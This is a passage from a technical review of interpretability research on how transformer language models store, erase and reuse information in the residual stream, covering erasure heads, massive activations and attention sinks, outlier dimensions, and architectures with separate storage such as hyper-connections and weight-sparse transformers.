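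These ratios alone could reflect a coincidence, since two sets of heads might respond to the same text in opposite ways. The last column of the table shows the results of a test in which Janiak and colleagues subtracted the layer 0 head's output from the vectors that the erasing heads copy from, but left it in place for every other component. The erasing mostly stopped, and they estimate that about 85 percent of the erasure in layer 2 depends on those heads reading the output. The ratio still fell somewhat after layer 2, so later components seem to contribute too.

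This is good causal evidence that some heads cancel what another head wrote, but it covers only one head in one small model. The experiments also did not identify any component that uses that head's output before it disappears, so the second step of the definition is still an assumption.

### Why erasure misleads direct logit attribution

Direct logit attribution estimates how much a component raises a token's score by applying the output layer to that component's output alone. Because the final stream is the sum of all the components' outputs, their attributions add up to the model's logit, once the method accounts for normalization. It is a mistake to treat one attribution as that component's effect, because this assumes that whatever the component wrote stays in the stream.

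Suppose a head adds 1 to the score difference between two tokens, and later heads respond by subtracting 0.6. Direct logit attribution assigns the first head an effect of 1, but removing that head would also remove the later subtraction, so the difference would fall by only 0.4.

The numbers for GELU-4L are close to those in this example. Janiak and colleagues compared the model's top two predictions at every position in 30 text samples. The attributions of the layer 0 head and the erasing heads were correlated at −0.70. On average, the erasing heads cancelled about 61 percent of the layer 0 head's apparent contribution.

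They also looked for words whose output directions align with what the head writes, and built prompts that lead to those words. After "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the model gives "bottom" a higher probability than "top", and the attribution method assigns part of this difference to the head. But the amount assigned stayed the same when the head received unrelated text of the same length. The same change had a large effect for four other heads with high attributions. The layer 0 head was evidently pushing towards "bottom" regardless of the text, so it wasn't working out the answer.

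The researchers chose these words to mislead attribution, so the examples don't indicate how often it goes wrong in practice. They recommend using prompts with different correct answers and adding activation patching, which also captures a component's indirect effects.

### Neighbouring layers that oppose each other

Larger models also cancel some of what they write, but often in the next layer, which is sooner than memory management would require. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026), Patrawala, Feng and colleagues compared the updates of different layers over about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, the updates of neighbouring layers had an average cosine similarity of about −0.2, mostly in the first two thirds of the network. If both updates have the same length, a cosine of −0.2 means the second layer removes a fifth of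 what the first one wrote. Layers further apart did not generally oppose each other. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models did not show the pattern.

In OLMo 7B, the opposition was absent 5 percent of the way through pretraining and had begun to appear by 21 percent. When the researchers scaled one layer's update up or down, it caused the next layer's opposition to strengthen or weaken nearly linearly.

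They then used derivatives to find out which parts of an update the next layer cancels. The update's strongest directions fell into two groups. Adding 1 to the stream along a direction in the first group made the next layer subtract about 1, while in the second group it made the next layer add about 0.5. The next layer therefore cancels some directions and reinforces others, instead of shrinking the whole update.

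Patrawala and colleagues argue that this is a strange way to free space, because information erased after one layer is available to only one layer. It would make more sense to erase it after several layers had used it, as with the head in GELU-4L, whose output survived all of layer 1. They propose instead, without testing the idea, that a layer writes several candidate features and the next layer, which has more context, removes the wrong ones. At the last three digits of "1,808,202", for example, a layer might write "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next might remove the first two.

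Alternatively, the next layer may move the information. Their analysis of derivatives measures how a layer responds along the same direction, so a value that the layer rewrote along a different direction would also look cancelled. Some of the opposition could therefore be representational drift. The same may be true of the opposing updates that Csordás and colleagues found in the first half of Llama 3.1 70B.

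### Information that has served its purpose

A better sign of memory management would be a value that disappears only after other components have used it. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, give a possible example from the 36-layer model Qwen3-4B. The model sees sentences with made-up labels and has to label a new one. A signal in the stream indicates whether any label has appeared more than once and helps later heads retrieve the right label. On one prompt, its value rose from 2.5 at layer 18 to 12.3 at layer 23, then fell after those heads had used it. Memory management would produce this order, but the result comes from a single prompt, and Gao and Gao did not test whether anything else used the space.

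Some stored values become unnecessary well before the output. *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues, 2026) studied two-layer transformers that sort numbers. In 17 models that relied on both attention layers, the researchers deleted the first attention layer's output from the stream as soon as the first MLP had read it. The models' predictions stayed the same at at least 98.5 percent of positions. Deleting the first MLP's output just before the final readout had similarly little effect in 12 of the models, but in the other five it left at most 47 percent of predictions unchanged. The experiment shows that many of these models could clear stored values with little effect on their predictions, but not that they do so themselves, since the researchers did the deleting.

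*Through the Looking Glass* (2026) reports that tens of thousands of components write large positive and negative amounts that nearly cancel by the final readout. It suggests that some of this canceling may be overhead from keeping a crowded stream organized, but doesn't establish that.

### When words replace their tokens

Language models also seem to lose information about individual tokens as they combine them into words. Llama 2 7B splits "northeastern" into four tokens, none of which means "north" or "east". *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson et al., 2024) trained linear probes on the residual stream at every layer of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B to identify the current token and its neighbours.

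At the last token of a multi-token word or a name such as "Star Wars", the probes quickly became worse in the early layers at identifying both that token and the ones before it. Other positions did not show the same drop. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model overwrites information about the separate tokens as it forms a representation of the whole word or name.

They then used the drop in probe accuracy to find sequences that a model might treat as single units. On Wikipedia text, about 45 percent of the sequences they found for Llama 2 were multi-token words or names, compared with 5 percent for Llama 3. The Llama 3 list included longer phrases such as "gold medalists", which may also be units, but there is no definitive list to check them against.

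This is the most suggestive evidence of overwriting in a large model, because old information becomes harder to read just as new information should be forming at the same position. But the probe results don't show whether the token's identity was erased or moved. Each probe learned one set of directions for all kinds of positions, so it could fail if the model encodes tokens differently at the ends of words. The study also did not identify any component that subtracts the old information, or test whether the word's meaning occupies the directions that previously encoded the tokens.

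### Other reasons to write a negative

Even a confirmed cancellation can have a purpose other than freeing space, such as correcting a prediction. *Copy Suppression* (2023) describes a late head in GPT-2 small that lowers the scores of tokens it attends to. In 78 percent of the cases where it attended strongly to a token, that token was among the ten whose scores it lowered most. The labelling circuit in Qwen3-4B has about two dozen heads that write against the most recent label. Removing them left the model biased towards that label, so they appear to correct the bias.

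A component may also compensate for another. If a layer writes 5 where later components need 3, the next layer can subtract 2. The projection ratio is then −0.4, but the variable is still in use. Patrawala and colleagues found similar compensation when they removed a layer's update completely: the next layer often wrote in the direction of the missing update instead of against it. They caution that such an extreme intervention puts the model in an unnatural state.

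A third possibility is that the cancelled output was mostly the same for every input. Suppose a head writes 10m + v, where m and v are orthogonal unit vectors, m is the same for every input, and v carries information. If later heads subtract 10m, the projection ratio falls from 1 to 1/101, or about 0.01, although all the information is still there. This could be part of the explanation in GELU-4L, where the head's contribution to the scores barely depended on the text. The causal test can't rule it out, because it hid the entire output from the erasing heads. Hiding only the output's average over many texts and positions would distinguish cancelling a constant from erasing information.

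### What would demonstrate reuse

To demonstrate reuse, researchers would have to find a later component that writes a different variable into the cleared subspace and another that reads it. They would then have to show that blocking the clearing corrupts the new variable. For example, if the old value is 3 and the new one is 5 along the same direction, the reading component should get 5 normally and 8 when the clearing is blocked.

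The leftover value could also hurt the model's performance in other ways, for example by changing the output scores directly. A careful test would therefore restore the old value only in the input to the component that reads the new variable, and compare the drop in performance with the drop caused by adding an equally large vector in an unrelated direction.

In a crowded stream, erasing features could help even if no new variable reuses their exact directions. In the earlier example with 10,000 features, having 20 active features instead of 50 eliminated nearly all of a simple reader's false alarms. Erasing 30 features that the model no longer needs would therefore make the others easier to read. To test for this benefit, researchers could block the erasure and measure errors across many features.

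No published experiment appears to have shown either kind of benefit in a trained language model. GELU-4L would be a natural model to test first because Janiak and colleagues can already block the erasure there. They have not reported what later components write along the cleared directions, or whether blocking the erasure makes anything else harder to read.

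## What do outlier dimensions and massive activations store?

Massive activations are easy to trace through the residual stream because they are thousands of times larger than the values around them. In Llama 2 13B, the fourth layer writes about −1,280 into one coordinate at the first token of every text, while a typical value has a magnitude of about 0.4. The large value hardly changes until the last few layers cancel it. Because its location is fixed and one layer writes most of it, it looks more like a variable in a compiled program than most of what the stream contains.

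### Two kinds of outlier

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) described and named massive activations in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*. They count an activation as massive if its magnitude is above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median. Massive activations occur in a few coordinates at a few tokens. In Llama 2 7B, they appear in coordinates 1415 and 2533, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break.

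An outlier dimension, by contrast, is a coordinate that is unusually large at many tokens. Using a definition from earlier work, Sun, Chen and colleagues found 10 outlier dimensions in Llama 2 7B and 25 in Llama 2 13B, none of which contained massive activations. But the two can coincide in other models. *From Attention to Activation* (Kaul, Ma and colleagues, 2024) reports coordinates in GPT-2 Medium that are large at every token and largest at the first.

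Outlier dimensions first drew attention because they caused problems. Vemula (2026), in *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust*, describes two findings from 2021. Kovaleva and others disrupted BERT by deleting a few of these dimensions, and Timkey and van Schijndel showed that they distort measures of similarity. For example, if two vectors both have the value 100 in one coordinate, and the rest of each vector has length 30 and is unrelated to the rest of the other, their cosine similarity is still 0.92.

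In 2022, Dettmers and others identified outlier dimensions as the main obstacle to running large models with 8-bit numbers. An 8-bit format has about 127 steps on each side of zero. If they have to reach 1,280, each step is about 10 wide, and every value between about -5 and 5 rounds to zero.

### A constant that some models can't lose

The massive activations in Llama 2 13B act like a bias, a constant that a layer adds whatever its input. Across 100 texts, the largest one had a standard deviation of about 1 percent of its average. When Sun, Chen and colleagues set the massive activations to zero at the layer where they first appear, perplexity rose from 4.88 to 5,729. Setting them to their average values left it at 4.88. The model's performance therefore depends on these values, but they carry almost no information about the text.

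*A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test on many more models and found that not all of them show the dependence. The table shows perplexity on Wikipedia text, with a start marker before each input.

| Model | Original | Set to zero | Set to average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 5.13 | 8,977 | 5.13 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 7.26 | 18,441 | 7.26 |
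| Mistral 7B | 4.99 | 26 million | 4.99 |
| Falcon 7B | 10.89 | 110 | 10.89 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 6.38 |
| Phi-4 14B | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |
| OPT-6.7B | 10.99 | 10.99 | 10.99 |

Owen and colleagues found no clear rule for which models break when the massive values are deleted, but noticed that damage tends to be severe when the values grow abruptly in the first few layers. The test may partly explain this, because it deletes the values only once, at the layer where they first qualify as massive. In Llama 2, a single layer produces nearly all of their growth, and no later layer restores them. In OPT and Phi-2, the values build up gradually over many layers, so later layers could replace most of what the deletion removed. A harmless deletion therefore doesn't prove that the values are useless.

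### How large they get

In the largest survey so far, *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026) recorded the largest activations in 24 models on 5,000 text samples. Twenty models met the criterion for massive activations, and in 22 the largest value was in the residual stream. The researchers don't mention excluding any positions, so these figures presumably include the first token. The last column of the table shows the ratio of the largest value to the median magnitude at the same token.

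| Model | Largest value | Median at that token | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 696,320 | 31.2 | 22,300 |
| Qwen3-32B | 35,328 | 12.4 | 2,800 |
| Qwen3-8B | 17,664 | 3.14 | 5,600 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13,248 | 5.00 | 2,600 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 7,968 | 13.9 | 570 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1,512 | 0.578 | 2,600 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 132 | 0.719 | 180 |

The ratio is more informative than the raw size because normalization makes the overall scale of the stream irrelevant to the output. Chen and colleagues point out that the largest value in Qwen3-30B-A3B, which activates only some of its parameters for each token, is 23 times smaller than in the ordinary Qwen3-32B. But the two models' ratios are nearly the same, so most of that gap reflects the overall scale of their streams. By contrast, the largest value in Qwen3.5-35B-A3B is modest in both raw size and ratio.

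Activation measurements that leave out the first token can be misleading. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) reported a maximum activation of about 8,000 for Qwen2.5-1.5B, in line with the table, but only 30 to 40 for Llama 3 8B. They recorded activations only at the words they were studying. Llama puts a start marker before the first word, so they probably missed the one token where its massive activations occur. Qwen models add no marker, and the first word of a sentence can carry the massive activations itself.

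According to *House of Cards* (2024), adding the marker at the start of a text can make the first punctuation mark lose its massive activations. Comparing models therefore requires specifying which tokens are counted and whether the input began with the marker.

### From one layer's weights to a constant vector

*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) explains how these values arise, mainly in Llama and Qwen models. One or two early blocks, usually MLPs, write them. In Llama 2 7B, the MLP in the second layer writes them.

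That MLP has gated neurons, which multiply two readings of the stream, and in a few of them both readings are along nearly the same direction s. For tokens that activate these neurons strongly, the gate function returns roughly its input, so the neuron in effect squares what it reads. The amount written to coordinate k is then approximately

λₖ (s·h)²

where h is the normalized stream and λₖ is a constant that is very large for a few coordinates. Ignoring learned gains, h has a squared length of 4,096 in this model. The squared term averages 1 for a token that points in a random direction, but is 1,024 for a token with a cosine of 0.5 to s, and 4,096 for one that lies exactly along it. Tokens that point even partly towards s therefore get enormous values, and the rest get almost nothing.

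All the affected coordinates share the same s, so they grow in fixed proportion to one another. The four largest values in one Llama 2 7B example fit this account if the top two are at one token and the next two at another. The ratio within each pair is then nearly the same, with 2,622/1,547 = 1.69 and 802/477 = 1.68.

The first token points towards s because it can attend only to itself. Each early attention head therefore applies a fixed linear map to it, whatever the text, and together these maps turn it towards s. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues put each vocabulary token in first position, at least 98 percent of them produced massive activations in all seven models tested. Punctuation marks and line breaks can also produce them because they attend mostly to themselves in early heads.

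Residual connections then carry the values forward. Later blocks typically add amounts 100 to 1,000 times smaller to the same coordinates, until one or a few blocks near the end write the opposite values. This is a clearer case of erasure than most in the previous section. The values are almost the same size every time, so a layer can learn to subtract a fixed amount despite normalization. The erasure comes too late to free much space for further computation.

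In between, normalization shrinks the rest of that token's vector so much that later components receive almost none of it. Llama 2 13B has 5,120 dimensions, and its two massive activations average −1,278 and −788. They give the first token's vector a length of about 1,500 and a root mean square of about 21. Normalization divides by the root mean square, so, again ignoring gains, the massive activations become −61 and −38, while a value of 3 elsewhere shrinks to 0.14. The next layer therefore receives almost identical vectors for tokens with massive activations, whatever words they represent.

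*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same sequence in Qwen3-4B. The MLP causes most of the growth in the first token's state, but the gains in the normalization step before the MLP also enlarge that token much more than the others. After the layer where this happens, the first token's state keeps nearly the same direction across different inputs and throughout the middle layers.

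### Why attention goes to a token with no content

A head can't attend to nothing, so many heads put most of their weight on the first token, which researchers call an attention sink. Kaul and colleagues found that the first token receives 52 percent of all attention in GPT-2 Medium.

A nearly constant vector suits this role. For a token with massive activations, a head's key depends on only a few coordinates and is nearly the same in every text, so the head can learn queries that match it by default. In Llama 2 7B, attention scores between ordinary tokens tend to be negative, while those for tokens with massive activations are slightly positive. The sink therefore receives the most attention unless another token scores higher. The head also copies a nearly constant vector from the sink, so it adds much the same vector at every position. In Qwen3-4B, attention sinks appear in the layer immediately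 after the massive activations.

### Separating the two phenomena

Massive activations and attention sinks usually occur together, but neither requires the other. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained a series of 7-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens each, changing one part of the design or training at a time. The sink ratio in the table shows how common attention sinks are among a model's heads.

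| Change | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Normalize each block's output as well as its input | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Replace normalization with a bounded function of each coordinate | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Add a gate to each head that depends on the current state | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| Train only on predictions at positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

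The second and third rows show sinks without very large activations, and the last row shows very large activations without sinks. Perplexity barely changed in any of them. The gate removed both, presumably because a head doesn't need a sink if the gate can reduce its output. Sinks stayed common when the gate didn't depend on the current state. They became rare when the training loss excluded early positions, where little context is available. Sun, Canziani and colleagues infer that sinks mainly help heads attend to nearby tokens rather than distant ones.

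However, normalizing the output doesn't reliably prevent massive activations, because learned gains can undo the limit that normalization sets. Gemma 2 uses a version of this design, Peri-LN, and activations in its 27-billion-parameter model still reach about 158,000. Owen and colleagues report that in Gemma 3, the output normalization itself produced values too large for a common 16-bit number format.

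Kaul and colleagues instead changed the formula for attention weights. With scores x₁, x₂ and so on, they used

weight on token i = exp(xᵢ) / (1 + Σ exp(xⱼ))

The added 1 lets the weights sum to less than 1. If ten tokens all score −5, their weights sum to 1 in a standard head but only 0.06 in a head with this formula. The change almost eliminated attention sinks in small GPT-2 models, but large values remained at tokens other than the first. Kaul and colleagues traced these to the optimizer.

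### Why particular coordinates stand out

The optimizer can make coordinate 1415 special, although nothing in the architecture does so apart from the normalization gains. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024) explains that plain gradient descent uses a single learning rate for every weight, whereas Adam in effect gives each weight its own. If one weight's gradient is steadily 1 and another's is steadily 0.01, Adam moves both by about the same amount. Training with Adam therefore depends on which directions are the coordinate axes.

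Kaul and colleagues tested this explanation on GPT-2 models with 130 million parameters, using their attention formula and a normalization step with a single gain. They measured kurtosis, which is about 3 if a vector's coordinates follow a normal distribution and much higher if a few coordinates dominate. Kurtosis was 140 with Adam and 70 with a related optimizer, RMSProp, but only 3 to 5 with plain gradient descent, which they ran for eight times as long. They designed OrthoAdam, which rotates each gradient by a fixed random matrix, applies Adam's scaling and rotates the result back. OrthoAdam reduced kurtosis to 3.0 with almost no loss of performance.

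They also compared the two changes separately and together in longer training runs. The third column shows how often the first token received the most attention.

| Attention formula | Optimizer | First token leads | Largest value, first token | Largest value, other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Adam | 53% | 7,018 | 1,015 |
| Modified | Adam | 2% | 1,134 | 968 |
| Standard | OrthoAdam | 42% | 4,285 | 433 |
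| Modified | OrthoAdam | 2% | 318 | 262 |

The modified attention formula removes most of what is special about the first token, while OrthoAdam mainly affects the outlier dimensions at other tokens. This is good evidence that the two kinds of outlier have partly different causes. The separation was less clear in a small Llama model, where OrthoAdam had no effect without the modified attention formula. Using a separate gain for each coordinate brought the outliers back even with OrthoAdam, which is expected if anything that treats coordinates individually can produce outliers in some of them.

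The optimizer may determine only the direction of a large component, not whether one exists. In a GPT-2 model with 350 million parameters, the two changes together reduced the largest value at ordinary tokens from about 3,800 to 333, with a kurtosis of 3.1. If the stream has 1,024 dimensions, as in the standard GPT-2 of that size, a vector with normally distributed coordinates and a maximum of 333 would be about 3,000 long. The original vector was at least 3,800 long, so the length changed much less than the largest value did. Some of the old outlier could remain as a direction spread over all the coordinates, which principal component analysis could detect but kurtosis can't.

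### A protected channel for the answer

Massive activations could also be a side effect of using the residual stream both as a workspace, which layers should be free to change, and as a place to assemble the final answer. Vemula tested whether outliers would disappear if the answer had its own channel.

The design has a scratch stream D, which layers can write to and erase from, and a protected stream C, which they can only add to:

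C ← C + c · P(D)

Here c is a learned gate between 0 and 1, and P is a learned map that starts as the identity. Layers read mainly from D. By the end of training, the output layer reads only C. Vemula trained models with 160 and 290 million parameters and compared them with standard transformers of similar perplexity.

An outlier appeared in the protected stream at both model sizes. In the table for the larger model, the first column of numbers compares the largest dimension with the median dimension. The second divides the largest dimension's size at the first token by its average size, and the third gives the share of layers in which the same dimension is the largest.

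| Stream | Largest vs median | First token vs average | Same dimension leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 28.3 | 1.01 | 92% |
| Standard, with normalized queries and keys | 6.8 | 0.13 | 50% |
| Scratch | 17.8 | 2.63 | 50% |
| Protected | 7.0 | 3.36 | 58% |
| Protected, with a stronger penalty on additions | 6.3 | 4.69 | 96% |

Vemula concludes that the model rebuilds the outlier wherever it reads its answer from, and that outliers therefore probably serve a function. But the protected stream receives everything from the scratch stream, through a map that initially copies it. Both streams have their outlier in dimension 22, so the protected stream's outlier may have been copied from the scratch stream. The effect of the stronger penalty is also ambiguous, because if the model adds to the protected stream less often, that stream changes less from layer to layer, and the same dimension will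 tend to remain the largest.

The baseline is also a problem because the leading dimension in the standard 290-million-parameter model is no larger at the first token than elsewhere, which makes it an outlier dimension and not a typical massive activation. Vemula trained only one model per configuration. The experiment shows that a separate answer channel isn't enough to prevent outliers, but it doesn't show that the channel needs them. Deleting dimension 22 only from the protected stream and measuring the loss would test more directly whether it does.

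### Artefact or function?

Models trained without large outliers perform just as well, which is evidence that the outliers are an artefact. But deleting massive activations from a trained model can destroy its performance, so there is also evidence that they serve a function. These findings are compatible because a model can depend on one solution even if others were available. Heads with standard attention benefit from being able to contribute little, and massive activations help them do so. Models trained with a gate or a different attention formula achieve this in another way.

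In an experiment that supports this reading, Sun, Chen and colleagues gave each head in a GPT-2 model an extra learned key and value that didn't belong to any token, and massive activations no longer developed. Owen and colleagues found that this change doesn't prevent them in every model, so a missing bias can't be the whole explanation. Vemula also cites a proof that softmax transformers need attention sinks for a certain class of tasks, and a proposal that massive activations regulate gradients during training. There is therefore better support for the claim that standard attention needs a sink than for the claim that it needs values in the thousands.

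Tracr's constant dimension and start marker do jobs similar to those of massive activations, although no study has established that trained models arrive at Tracr's solution. The marker's attention score is higher than those of unselected tokens, much as a sink's score in Llama 2 7B is higher than those of most ordinary tokens. But Tracr's constant is available at every position, whereas massive activations occur at only a few and affect other positions through attention. A compiled marker also leaves the rest of its token's vector readable, while a massive activation leaves almost none of it readable after normalization.

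### A fixed slot without a variable

Massive activations have a more fixed location than almost anything else researchers have found in a trained residual stream. In Llama 2 7B, they stay in the same two coordinates from layer 2 to about layer 30 of 32, at nearly constant values. Only one or two blocks write these values and a few erase them, but a large share of the model's heads read them.

Replacing the slot's value with its average over many texts changes nothing, so the value is not a program variable. At most, its presence marks a token as the start of the text or as a suitable sink, much like Tracr's dimension for the start marker. Outlier dimensions may carry more information. Chen and colleagues cite work by Macocco and others (2025) in which outlier dimensions in the last layer help a model predict frequent words. Such a dimension would hold a general tendency that many predictions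 share, which is still very different from a single variable that only a few designated components read.

Both kinds of outlier are so large that they can also be mistaken for evidence about the rest of the layout. Two of them dominated the raw comparison of layers in the tuned-lens study, and in Pythia-6.9B they overlap with the two directions whose deletion stopped the model from copying. Measurements of variance, similarity or damage from deletion are therefore hard to interpret until researchers check how much of the result comes from a few constants.

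## Do trained models use separate storage when the architecture provides it?

If gradient descent favours clean slots but an ordinary residual stream is too crowded to keep them, a model with more room or separate compartments should develop a more program-like layout. Vemula's protected stream was a small test of this. Four other designs change the storage more drastically, and they differ in what they leave to training.

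| Design | What the architecture fixes | What training decides |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer Programs | every variable has its own slot | which slots each head reads and what it computes |
| Hyper-connections | each token has several streams | how much each block reads from and writes to each stream |
| Residual Matrix Transformer | each token has a matrix that components access with keys | the keys, and so how much they overlap |
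| Weight-sparse transformers | nearly all weights are zero | which weights remain and what each coordinate stores |

### A slot for every variable

*Learning Transformer Programs* (Friedman, Wettig and Chen, 2023) trains transformers that convert exactly into Python code. In the basic version, every variable has k possible values and is stored as a one-hot block of k dimensions. Each attention head selects one variable for its queries, one for its keys and one for its values. A learned table pairs each query value with one key value, and the head copies from the nearest position that matches. The model appends the result to the stream as a new block instead of adding it to the existing ones. With L layers of H heads, the final stream has (2 + LH)k dimensions, where the 2 counts the token and its position.

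This gives the model all five properties of a compiled layout before training begins, so training only has to find the selectors and tables. Gradient descent can't adjust a discrete choice directly, so training uses probabilities over the options and gradually sharpens them until one option remains.

The learned programs exceeded 99 percent accuracy on five of seven small tasks from the RASP language, with inputs of at most 8 or 16 tokens. They reached 98.4 percent on a task that involves counting tokens with equal frequencies, but only 75.7 percent on ranking tokens by frequency.

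The learned programs often differ greatly from what a person would write. One sorting program has about 300 lines and relies on many heuristics. One of its heads checks whether the input contains a 1 at early output positions and a 4 at later ones. If it finds a 4, the program is more likely to output 4 at positions three to six. This is a reasonable guess for short lists, but a RASP sorter would count how many values are smaller than each element. The learned algorithm is messy even though every variable in the program has a known address.

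When Friedman and colleagues raised the maximum length and vocabulary size from 8 to 16, accuracy fell, and in the hardest setting the programs were more than 50 percentage points behind standard transformers. To find out why, the researchers studied string reversal, which a two-layer program can solve at any length. Gradient descent didn't find such a program from a random start, and accuracy was about 24 percent. When they set the selectors and attention tables to the right values and trained everything else, accuracy reached 99.9 percent in two of three runs and 81 percent in the third. When they left only the second head's selectors random, accuracy was at most 20 percent.

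Transformer Programs also restrict attention and use discrete weights, so comparing them with standard transformers doesn't isolate the effect of separate slots on performance. On a practical task, labelling names in news articles, Transformer Programs had an F1 score of 76.1, compared with 70.5 for the standard transformer.

### Several streams, one favourite

Hyper-connections give each token n residual streams, h₁ to hₙ. Before each attention or MLP block, the model combines them into a single input, and afterwards it distributes the block's output u among them:

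input = Σ pₛhₛ, hₛ ← Σ Aₛₜhₜ + qₛu

The read weights p, the write weights q and the mixing matrix A can vary by token. In a common version called mHC, the entries of A are never negative and each row and column sums to 1, which keeps repeated mixing from making the streams grow without bound.

The streams are only partly separate, because each block reads a weighted sum of them. Suppose stream 1 stores 3 along some direction and stream 2 stores 5 along the same direction. A block that reads both streams with a weight of 1 gets 8 and can't recover the two values from that sum. A weight near zero would effectively remove one stream, but the weights apply to the whole block, so two heads in the same layer can't read different streams.

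Alimaskina, Molodtsov and Beznosikov (2026), in *Analyzing Stream Collapse in Hyper-Connections*, examined language models with four streams and about 120 or 360 million parameters. In the smaller model, one stream soon supplied most of what the blocks read, received most of what they wrote and grew much longer than the others. They also trained crosscoders to find features shared by the streams at a given layer. One stream had most of the features in the earliest layers, and another had most from layer 4 onwards. However, they assigned each feature to the stream where its direction was longest, so a stream may have had more features only because its values were larger.

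They suggest that this collapse happens because all the streams start as identical copies of the token's embedding. A stream that gains a small advantage by chance grows, contributes more to later inputs and receives more updates. Mixing doesn't correct the imbalance, because the streams exchange little after the earliest layers. When the researchers switched off mixing in five of every six layers, perplexity went from 26.22 to 25.93 in the smaller model and from 24.51 to 24.54 in the larger one.

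Their remedy, Learned Stream Scaling, multiplies each coordinate of each initial copy by its own learned scale. The scales start slightly different, so the streams differ from the beginning. With four streams of 768 dimensions, this adds only 3,072 parameters. The scaling made the streams' lengths more even and lowered perplexity in the smaller model from 26.22 to 25.65. Adding streams also helped distribute use more evenly, but it was still uneven with 16 streams. However, more even lengths don't show that the streams hold different variables.

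In *Ablate and Rescue*, Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026) tested what the streams contain by intervening on a model with four streams and 781 million parameters. They set two streams to zero at one layer, then restored one and measured how much of the damage to the predictions this repaired. On average, restoring one stream repaired 58 to 84 percent of the damage, depending on the pair. Streams 0 and 2 could each repair most of the damage from losing both. Peng and colleagues interpret this as redundancy, and they found no pair in which the model needed both streams to recover.

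The streams could produce these numbers without containing copies of the same information. The researchers measured damage by KL divergence, which for small changes grows roughly with the square of the change in the logits. If two streams push the logits equally far in the same direction, deleting both does about four times as much damage as deleting one. Restoring either then repairs about 75 percent of the damage, even if different computations produced their contributions. The results are still hard to reconcile with a layout where each stream holds variables that the others lack.

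Streams do specialize when the training objective requires it. Agarwal, Maitri and colleagues (2026), in *Objective-Specialized Residual Streams in Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections*, fine-tuned a pretrained text encoder to search for documents both by matching words and by matching meaning. In one version, both objectives used the average of all the final streams, and the streams stayed highly similar throughout the network. In the other, each objective used its own half of the streams, and the two halves diverged from each other only in the last layers.

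The split also improved search. In the smaller encoder with two streams, separating the objectives raised the average ranking score from 0.4310 to 0.4486 on a scale from 0 to 1. An ordinary encoder with one stream scored 0.4315, so the second stream helped only when the objectives were separate. The gain remained when Agarwal and colleagues switched off mixing, which suggests it came from the read and write weights. But they fine-tuned for only one pass over 90,000 examples, starting from identical streams. Pretraining with separate objectives might produce an earlier split.

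### More room in a matrix

The streams in hyper-connections all pass through one shared input. Mak and Flanigan (2025), in *Residual Matrix Transformers*, instead replaced each token's vector with a matrix M that components address with keys. To store a data vector x under a key w, a component adds the matrix wxᵀ. To read with a key r, a later component computes

rᵀM = Σ (r·wᵢ)xᵢᵀ

If the keys are orthogonal unit vectors, reading with w₁ returns exactly x₁. If w₁ and w₂ instead have a cosine similarity of 0.2, it returns x₁ + 0.2x₂. This is the same interference as in an ordinary stream, but a single angle between two keys determines how much of one entire data vector is mixed into the other when it is read.

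Attention heads read and write with these keys instead of large matrices. Enlarging the stream only lengthens the keys, so doubling its size adds less than 1 percent to the parameters and computation. In a standard transformer, doubling the stream's width doubles the number of parameters.

The largest model had a residual stream four times the size of its standard counterpart's. It reached the same training loss with 58 percent fewer arithmetic operations (FLOPs), since it needed 28 percent fewer operations per token and 41 percent fewer tokens. It still took 4 percent longer because the hardware ran the new operations less efficiently.

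This model has 24 layers, and in each one the attention heads and the MLP together write 32 data vectors of 64 numbers, for a total of 768 vectors. A stream of the original size has room for 16 orthogonal keys and the enlarged one has room for 64, so the average number of writes per orthogonal key falls from 48 to 12. Components must still share keys, though several of them may write the same variable. Mak and Flanigan compared losses and resource use rather than the angles between trained keys, so we can't conclude from their results that individual features overlap less.

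### Very few connections

In a weight-sparse transformer, each component can read from or write to only a few coordinates of the stream. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained such models on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

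It is reasonable to look for variables in individual coordinates of a sparse model's residual stream, because rotating the stream would make most of the model's zeros nonzero. In an ordinary transformer, the same rotation has little effect.

The researchers then searched for the smallest circuit that could perform each of 20 simple tasks with the rest of the model held at its average values. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with the same pretraining loss. One circuit, with 12 nodes and 9 connections, determines whether a string closes with a single or a double quotation mark. The first MLP writes to one coordinate that marks an opening quotation mark of either kind and another that is positive for double and negative for single. An attention head in layer 10 uses the first coordinate to find the mark and copies the second. Both variables thus remain readable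 in fixed coordinates across many layers, much as they would in a compiled program. The circuit's four main parts have only 41 connections to the rest of the network.

Another circuit tracks how deeply lists are nested. It averages a signal for opening brackets over the text so far, much like the frac_prevs program, and writes the result to a single coordinate. The average shrinks as a list gets longer, so Gao and colleagues correctly predicted that long lists would cause errors. Long lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability. But this layout is less tidy than Tracr's because three coordinates carry the original bracket signal and heads in two layers write the average.

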